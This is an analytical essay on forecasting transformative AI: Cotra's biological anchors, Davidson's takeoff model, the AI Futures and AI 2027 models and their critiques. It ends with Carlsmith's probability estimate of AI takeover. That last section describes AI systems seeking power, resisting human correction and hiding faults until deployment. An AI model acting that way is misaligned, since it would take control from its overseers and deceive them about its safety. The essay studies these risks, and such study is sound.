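Supply also benefits from *algorithmic progress*, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If better methods let developers do with one FLOP what used to take ten, forecasters count that as ten times the compute. They call the result *effective compute*:

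$$\text{effective compute} = \text{dollars spent} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

The forecast date is the year in which effective compute meets the requirement.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that the largest training run uses 10²⁴ FLOP, that physical compute grows c-fold each year, and that algorithms become a times as efficient each year. The number of years until effective compute reaches a requirement R is

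$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(R/10^{24})}{\log_{10}(c\,a)}$$

If physical compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 5.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 10³⁶ | 10.2 years | 13.7 years |

The second requirement is a million times larger than the first, but at the faster growth rate it takes only five more years to reach. At that rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about ten months. Forecasters can therefore make useful estimates of the date while knowing very little about the requirement, as long as growth stays fast. If growth slows, the same uncertainty about the requirement produces a much wider range of dates.

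### Cotra's biological anchors

Nobody has built an AI system that could transform the world, so nobody has measured how much compute it takes to train one. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a reference point instead. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute developers would need to train a "transformative model" with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that a transformative model is one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

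Cotra's estimates start from six *anchors*, which are biological quantities or comparisons with the brain. Two of them are amounts of computation that nature has already done. A brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in the billion or so seconds from birth to the age of 32. For evolution, she assumed that 10²¹ creatures, each with about the computing power of a tiny worm, were alive at any time over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

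The other four anchors use a formula for the cost of training a neural network:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the compute the network uses to process as much material as a person takes in during one second. H is the *effective horizon*, the length of experience, in seconds, that makes up one training example. P is the number of adjustable connections in the network, and KP^α is the number of examples it needs, with α about 0.8. Cotra set F at 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of connections in a brain. If each example lasts a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds) and the network needs about one example per connection, the cost is

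$$10^{16}\times(3\times10^{7})\times(3\times10^{14}) \approx 10^{38}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is her median for the long-horizon anchor. The short- and medium-horizon anchors use the same network with shorter examples. The genome anchor keeps the long examples but assumes only 750 million adjustable numbers, one for each byte of information in human DNA.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Probability |
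|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
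| None of these | Requirement above the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra acknowledged that much of this was judgement. She multiplied the lifetime figure by about a thousand, because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's, and called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary. She gave an 80 percent chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone else might say a third.

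She was most uncertain about the horizon. In one version of the problem, a fraction q of the training examples teach the quickest skills, the same fraction of the remainder teach slower ones, and so on. The average example lasts 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, so training takes about 150,000 times as much compute in the second case. She had no data that could determine q.

She did use the fact that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. She argued that if so little compute could produce a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. She therefore ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's and lowered the probability of those between that level and 10²⁷ FLOP. Dennis Meadows had settled World3's equipment lifetime by a similar argument. In both cases, the fact used to narrow the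 parameter cannot also be used to validate the model.

### When developers could afford it

On the supply side, Epoch AI reports that Cotra assumed algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and the price of compute would halve every two and a half. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. Together, these rates would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, compared with 15 in the illustrative calculation. At that pace, the seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the short- and long-horizon anchors would take about 18 years to cross instead of six.

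Cotra also assumed that the price of compute stops falling after a millionfold improvement, and that no developer spends more than 1 percent of the yearly output of the world's largest economy on a training run. The illustrative calculation shows why a spending ceiling is necessary. If 10²⁴ FLOP costs $10 million, as AlphaStar's price suggests, and hardware improves at Cotra's rate, the run that meets the lower requirement after five years costs about $9 billion. The run that meets the higher one after ten years costs about $8 trillion, more than a quarter of yearly US output. Nobody would pay that, so growth in physical compute would have to slow well before then.

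Combining the estimates of compute required and compute available gave a probability of about 8 percent that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model overstated the chance of an early arrival, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and understated the chance of a late one, because researchers would eventually find methods that did not depend on scaling up those of 2020.

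In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and her probability of it by 2030 to 15 percent. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that short training examples would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. Her biological anchors had not changed since 2020, and the revision came mostly from inputs she had set by judgment.

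### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's forecast, AI does not speed up its own development. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) focuses on that effect. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked how long the world would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He called this period the takeoff.

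He kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement and added a link between effective compute and automation. In his best-guess run, training AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training AI that can do 20 percent of them takes 10³². He had to estimate this gap of four orders of magnitude from indirect evidence. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Differences in brain size and intelligence among people suggested about two orders of magnitude. He thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

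He then calculated how fast effective compute would grow. In his model, investors sharply increase their spending once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks. For a few years, developers can also spend more by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. After that, he guessed, worldwide spending on chips would double about every three years. He also estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative software research yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Progress continues only if research effort keeps growing.

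With human investment alone, crossing the gap takes about eight years in a simple version of the model and about twelve in the full one. AI shortens this by doing some of the research. If it takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Automating half the tasks at least doubles output, and could raise it as much as eightfold if tireless AI workers can partly make up for the shortage of human ones.

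A rough calculation shows how strong the loop is. If progress speeds up by a factor of exactly 1/(1 − x), and x rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent across the gap, each stretch of the gap takes (1 − x) times as long as it would without AI. Since (1 − x) averages 0.4, a gap that would take eight years without AI takes a little over three. This ignores the growing difficulty of research, but Davidson's full simulation produced nearly the same ratio, with automation cutting twelve years to about five.

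He ran the simulation many times with parameters drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible, a method called *Monte Carlo* simulation. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median year for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same compute requirements. The difference came entirely from faster growth in spending, the feedback loop, and the possibility of running trained AI systems on huge amounts of compute.

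*GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, is of the same kind. It also simulates consumption and investment, and it assumes that expanding chips and other capital quickly is costly, which slows the loop.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025 and corrected it in January 2026. The group had previously written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems quickly take over AI research. The new model uses *time horizons* measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead of deriving the requirement from the brain. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take skilled people.

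The modellers relate time horizon to effective compute, extend the trend, and guess what horizon a system would need to replace all the programmers at an AI company. They call such a system an *automated coder*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, was unsure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or a hundred years would be needed.

The core of the model is a pair of equations:

$$E = C\,S, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta}\;T\,X$$

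E is effective compute, C is the physical compute used for training, and S is the efficiency of the software. Progress in software depends on X, the rate at which the company runs experiments, and on T, its *research taste*, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting them. The parameter β measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. Experiments need both programmers and compute:

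$$X=\left[\alpha\,(C_x^{0.65})^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,(L^{0.5})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

C_x is the compute set aside for experiments, and L is the work of human and AI programmers. The exponents give diminishing returns, so doubling the programmers raises their contribution by only about 41 percent. The weight α sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and ρ determines how far one can substitute for the other. The model uses a ρ slightly below zero, so a company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for experiments to run.

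The feedback passes through L and T, since AI systems with more effective compute write more code and develop better taste. The question is whether this can sustain itself after AI has taken over the research. Suppose that compute and the rate of experiments stay fixed, and that taste rises as the power m of effective compute. The growth rate of software is then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{\,m-\beta}$$

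where k is a constant. If m is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and growth accelerates until it nears physical limits. If m is smaller, growth slows down. In the modellers' median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research would take 20 percent longer than the last if taste were the only factor. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings got faster.

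The feedback loops in the AI Futures model produce either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on which of two uncertain numbers is larger. By contrast, Meadows and colleagues claimed that World3's feedback loops mattered much more than its numbers.

The date of the automated coder depends heavily on a third number, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Suppose, with invented figures, that an automated coder is ten doublings away and the next doubling takes five months. (The model measures effort in effective compute rather than months.) If every doubling takes equally long, the coder arrives in 50 months. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it arrives in 33 months, and if each takes 10 percent more, it arrives in 80.

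METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's simpler model leaves out time horizons and does not treat programming and research taste as separate skills. It therefore does not cover what happens after AI has taken over the research, which the AI Futures model was partly built to explore. This limitation is reasonable because the forecast depends less on a parameter that nobody can measure well.

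The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters have empirical support and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Its members also adjust the output by hand. Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave a one-in-ten chance that the date would fall after 2085.

### Compared with World3

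The mechanics of Davidson's simulation and World3 have much in common. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which documents the simulation, sets out three production functions, for ordinary goods, hardware research and software research. Their output in one time step determines the capital, compute and automation available in the next, just as World3 updates its stocks. Both models have a reinforcing loop. In World3, factories make machines for more factories, and in Davidson's model, AI does research that produces better AI.

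World3 and Davidson's model also both rely on curves drawn through very few points. World3's modellers did this for pollution, and Davidson had no observations of AI that could do 20 or 100 percent of cognitive tasks. He also treated every kind of algorithmic progress as a single multiplier on compute, as World3 treated every mineral as one resource. His model therefore leaves out any discovery that would let AI do something no amount of 2020-style training could achieve.

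Growth in World3 uses up a finite stock, so it can reverse. In the AI models, spending ceilings, increasingly difficult research and limits on experiments slow growth without reversing it. The AI models also do not simulate a disaster. World3 calculates a fall in population, whereas Davidson says his framework cannot predict whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone. His model estimates when AI will reach a given capability, and any claim that this capability is dangerous needs a separate argument.

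The inputs to these forecasts are easier to measure than World3's were. Researchers can count the FLOP in a training run and look up the price of chips, while World3's single pollution variable had no unit that anyone could measure. Algorithmic progress falls somewhere in between. Most measurements in particular fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but Davidson, following Cotra, raised this to two and a half years for the systems he cared about, to be conservative.

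Forecasters also attach probabilities to their results, whereas each World3 run produced a single path. This is an improvement because it shows that Davidson's takeoff might last less than a year or more than a decade. But a Monte Carlo simulation samples from ranges that the modelers chose and keeps the equations fixed. The AI Futures Project's revisions show how much the equations matter. Its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one. At the longer end of that range, about two years of the shift came from giving early AI systems a smaller effect on research, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. The new model gives only a 9 percent chance that coding will be fully automated before the old model's median date.

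## Are the parameters of compute-anchored forecasts validated?

The parameters of compute-anchored forecasts are only partly validated. Training compute, spending and chip prices are documented, and researchers can estimate algorithmic progress within a wide margin of error. But the compute requirement and the speed-up from automating research are still judgements, because the AI systems they describe don't exist yet.

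Even the records of training compute have gaps, because companies are secretive about their training runs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project guessed that nobody had yet used substantially more compute than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but described its uncertainty as extremely wide.

### How the growth rates turned out

Cotra's 2020 forecast is old enough to check. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares her assumptions and Davidson's with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI's data and projections. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

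| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Over five years, the difference between annual growth factors of 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of about 230. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of the error came from algorithms. The forecasters did well on spending and chip prices, though they left out the growing length of training runs.

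Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. She lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model, which nobody had trained. Alexander thinks progress was faster for the most advanced models than for image recognition, because researchers had already found the easy improvements in image recognition, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

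This number came from data, unlike the curves in World2 that Nordhaus criticized. But the data described a different task, and Cotra's adjustment made the estimate worse. Even without the adjustment, the estimate would have been 1.7, still well short of 3.

The newer figure is not settled. In December 2025, Epoch AI put algorithmic progress at a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The table below shows how much this uncertainty matters. It assumes that physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and that the requirement is twelve orders of magnitude away, the distance Alexander gives for Cotra's forecast.

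| Algorithms improve per year | Effective compute grows per year | Years to reach the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time (no progress) | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 17.9 |
| 3 times | 10.8 times | 11.6 |
| 6 times | 21.6 times | 9.0 |
| 50 times | 180 times | 5.3 |

An error in the growth rate of physical compute matters much less. If algorithms improved threefold a year and physical compute grew fivefold a year instead of 3.6-fold, the wait would shorten from 11.6 years to 10.2.

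### A measured correction and a judged one

*Takeoff speeds update*, a rerun of Davidson's model, lets readers separate the effect of better data from that of a new judgement. The original best-guess run reached full automation of the economy in about 2040. Substituting Epoch AI's growth rates alone brought this forward to late 2034.

The second change was an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1 to 100 percent automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so this estimate also determines how much compute full automation requires. That requirement fell from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². This change alone moved the forecast date for full automation up to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. With some allowance for slower growth in spending and for uncertainty, the mean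 date was 2030.

The number set by judgment therefore moved the date further than the measured ones did. The update concedes that its estimate, between 1 and 10 percent, is "hard to ground empirically". Its indirect evidence includes METR's finding that leading models matched people who had worked for about four hours on research engineering tasks. The update also found that the final dates depended fairly little on the choice of estimate, which is plausible because faster growth in effective compute makes the date less sensitive to the requirement.

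Alexander's account makes the correction look more like a matter of updating the data. He says that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, but using Epoch AI's rates in Davidson's model moves its forecast only about halfway from 2040 to late 2028.

### The argument about the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, rejected Cotra's method altogether. According to Alexander, he distrusted the anchors and expected discoveries that nobody could express as a reduction in compute. He also argued that transformative AI had to arrive earlier than she forecast, because either existing methods would succeed soon or researchers would find better ones well before 2050.

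*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that when guesses are multiplied together, their errors partly cancel only if every guess has some connection to the truth. If someone multiplies five such guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The post's example of a guess without that connection is the evolution anchor, where more than 90 percent of the computation took place in nematodes, tiny worms that had no obvious bearing on how humans evolved.

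Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. This shows that including the extreme anchors had little effect, but it does not validate the anchor that remains.

The blogger Nostalgebraist made a better objection, pointing out that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two parameters. His main example was the continued fall in the price of computing, an assumption that has caused no problems so far. He mentioned only briefly that Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress from one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought her model overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had let readers change the inputs, but her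 published forecast still gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

Whether Yudkowsky was right about new discoveries depends on whether *test-time compute*, the extra calculation a model does while working out an answer, counts as one. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* treats it as the kind of shift he had in mind, because progress sped up even though GPT-5 probably took at most ten times the training compute of GPT-4. Each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times more than the last. Alexander considers test-time compute too small a change to count, and a commenter on the post adds that it soon costs more than hiring people. Test-time compute is a real problem for Cotra's framework, which predicts ability from training compute alone, but it doesn't prove that the framework was uninformative.

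Only the growth rates have been tested against what happened. The arrival date is harder to test because transformative AI has not arrived. When Alexander writes that an arrival in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", he is comparing an old forecast with newer ones.

Epoch AI has tried to replace the biological anchors with something measurable. Its Direct Approach model uses *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to how a language model's errors fall as training compute grows, to estimate how much compute would make a language model's output indistinguishable from a person's. *Now this is forecasting* reports that the estimate is sensitive to uncertain parameters, including the threshold for indistinguishability, and that it assumes the laws hold far outside the range where researchers measured them.

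### What titotal found in the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Two months later, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) reviewed its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The model forecasts the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do the work of a leading company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version starts from METR's 80 percent time horizon, which was 15 minutes at the time, and extends it to a threshold. One forecaster set the threshold at a month and a half, and another, Eli Lifland, set it at ten years.

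About 40 percent of the probability went to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

If the first doubling of the horizon takes time $T_0$ and each later doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before, the total time for n doublings approaches $T_0/\alpha$ as n increases. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median arrival date of 2035. The forecasters gave little reason for choosing 10 percent and did not vary it in their simulations.

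The model also sped up all its curves to account for AI's help with research. When titotal ran this part backwards in time, it implied that AI research was moving about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated the gain from AI tools at 3 to 30 percent. With the speed-up included, the accelerating curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

The forecasters preferred a second version, which started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. Their write-up fitted a curve to past scores, but the code instead used dates that each forecaster entered by hand. At first titotal called the write-up's account of this a falsehood, but he withdrew the word because a table did list the hand-set dates. The curve also relied on an assumed maximum score. When titotal let a program choose the maximum,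 the result was a score that AI had nearly reached already.

Finally, he drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points to trust. Depending on the curve and the threshold, the superhuman coder was forecast to arrive as early as mid-2026, as late as 2035, or never.

### The reply and the corrections

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Lifland and his co-authors accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500. The poor backward run was largely due to a bug. They had guessed that AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. The code interpolated between 1.1 and 8.5, when it should have interpolated between the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then added one. Halfway along, this gives

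$$\sqrt{1.1\times 8.5}\approx 3.06 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad 1+\sqrt{0.1\times 7.5}\approx 1.87$$

Fixing this bug moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections together, including those prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The authors regard such changes as normal in a young field and say that an imperfect model is better than intuition alone.

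They defended the accelerating curve itself. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which it can reach with finite compute only if the doublings of that horizon get easier. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over between tasks, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than going from one minute to two.

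They answered the nanosecond test by saying that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer doubling time. On that rule, the curve would take about 160 years to climb from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. This answers the mathematical objection, but α is still a guess. If it is lowered from 10 to 8 percent, the curve reaches an infinite horizon in 56 months instead of 45. Lifland wrote down his intuitions about how hard each doubling would be, without looking at what they implied, and found the curve too aggressive at short horizons. He kept it because he found nothing better that was equally simple.

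After the fix, the accelerating curve matched the past well. The authors admit this was partly luck, since they had not tried it before publishing. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Even a close match would not have settled much. METR's figures rise from about 2 seconds for GPT-3 in 2020 to 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, or 8.8 doublings in a little under five years. The next table applies three simple rules to that period and extends them forward, ignoring any speed-up from AI research.

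| Rule | Years from 2 seconds to 15 minutes | Years from 15 minutes to 1.5 working months | Years from 15 minutes to 10 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 5.1 | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 3.3 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 4.5 months at the 15-minute mark, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 5.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The first and third rules both come within a year of the record, but their dates for Lifland's threshold differ by more than six years. The growth years of World3 were weak evidence for the same reason.

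### Predictions that have come due

Earlier forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a mixed record. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, its own forecast, and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories. The average across individual predictions is higher, at 75 percent, because nearly half of them concerned compute, which grew mostly as expected. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted.

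The worst benchmark forecast in *AI 2027* was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI has since audited the benchmark and found that many of its tests reject correct solutions, so this miss is weak evidence of slow progress.

Progress on METR's 80 percent time horizon ran at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does. It ran at 0.66 times the predicted pace when compared with the graph that the project had shown to the public. As titotal had complained, that graph did not come from the model. It also contained a bug that made near-term growth too fast.

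Forecasters who expected slower progress have also been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Cotra's growth rates were also too low. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey for 2025, which the AI Futures Project cites for comparison, overestimated the SWE-bench score but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

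### Where time horizons stop being measurable

Time horizons have grown faster than METR's original seven-month doubling time implied. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by others are closer to four months. METR's 50 percent horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. Over that period, a seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of just under four hours, and the accelerating rule in the table above would have given about nine.

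This is a success for people who expected fast progress, but it does not show that the doublings are getting shorter. Four doublings in thirteen months also fit a constant doubling time of a little over three months. More data would normally settle the question, but METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it also fixed a modelling problem that had inflated some recent values by up to a quarter. The AI Futures Project points out that the long-run trend joins three sets of tasks with different properties. The people METR timed were also not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand, as titotal notes, so a horizon relative to specialists would be shorter.

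The thresholds in the *AI 2027* model are far beyond 16 hours. A month and a half of work is about 250 hours, which is four doublings from 16, and ten years is about 20,000 hours, which is ten doublings from 16. The model also requires 80 percent reliability, which puts the thresholds even further away. METR would need much longer tasks to follow the trend that far, and these are expensive because people have to do them first.

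### The untested feedback loop

The forecasts rely most heavily on assumptions about a stage that no company has reached, in which AI does most of the research that improves AI. Accurate predictions of coding ability do not validate those assumptions. An AI can complete longer tasks without making its developers' research much faster, because experiments still take compute and time.

The existing evidence concerns *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up research. *AI 2027* predicted that uplift would reach 1.9 for AI software research by the end of 2026. In METR's randomised trial of AI coding tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use the tools. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, and the median answer was that AI doubled their coding output. The AI Futures Project thinks a doubling in coding output means much less than a doubling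 in research overall. It graded uplift as behind its prediction, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Even the people who modelled the feedback loop were therefore uncertain about its starting value.

The later values are further from any data. In the central scenario of *Takeoff speeds update*, algorithmic efficiency improves by six or seven orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. At Epoch AI's rate of a threefold improvement each year, it would improve by about one order of magnitude in two years. The two formulas in the *AI 2027* code show how little can be inferred from the present about such a period. Both start with an uplift of 1.1 and end at 8.5, but halfway along one gives 3.06 and the other 1.87, and the forecasters chose between them by intuition.

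## How are probabilities of AI takeover built, and can they be checked?

Compute-anchored forecasts estimate when AI might reach a given level of ability, but not whether people would stay in control of it. Researchers who estimate the probability of losing control usually divide the path to disaster into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those probabilities. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which sets out six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra and Davidson also worked.

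### Carlsmith's six premises

His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and accurately model what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Because power helps with almost any objective, he expects a system with faulty objectives to have a reason to seek power and to resist people who try to take it back.

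| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier ones hold | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Collections of specialised systems might do the work |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training might remove most visible power-seeking |
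| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents would come first and serve as warnings |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

By an existential catastrophe he means an event that drastically reduces what human civilisation could become, so people could survive one. The product is

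$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx 5\%$$

The third premise compares the difficulty of building safe systems with the difficulty of building unsafe ones that people would still want to use, and Carlsmith found the comparison hard to judge. Even if safe systems were very hard to build, the premise could be false if unsafe ones did so badly in testing that nobody wanted them. An unsafe system might still be deployed if it hid its faults until afterward, or if a company knew the risk and accepted it because its rivals were doing the same.

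Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit the six premises. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 percent. Progress in AI capabilities cannot account for all of the increase, because even if the first two premises were certain, his original probabilities for the other four would multiply to only 9.9 percent. He must also have raised his probability for a later premise or for disasters outside the six.

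### How far the answer moves

In a compute-anchored forecast with fast growth, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by less than a year. In a forecast that multiplies probabilities, a tenfold error in any premise changes the result tenfold. If the two premises at 40 percent were at 70 percent instead, the total would be about 16 percent. At 10 percent each, it would be about 0.3 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for all the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

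Other people have estimated the same six probabilities. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events, for their estimates. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise. Earlier reviewers had answered a similar survey. They included Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI Futures Model, and David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the whole argument.

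| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% | 75% |
| 4. Major damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
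| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 30% | 44% |
| Overall estimate they gave | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 30% | 65% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. He moved his estimates only a little towards theirs, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less concerned than he was.

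The table shows where people disagree, as defenders of such numbers hope it will. Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and the third and fifth premises account for a factor of 32,000. They hardly differ on whether APS systems are possible by 2070. Readers can also replace any figure and get a new total in seconds, whereas the Sussex group needed the World3 team's technical papers to rerun that model.

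### Does multiplying stages bias the answer down?

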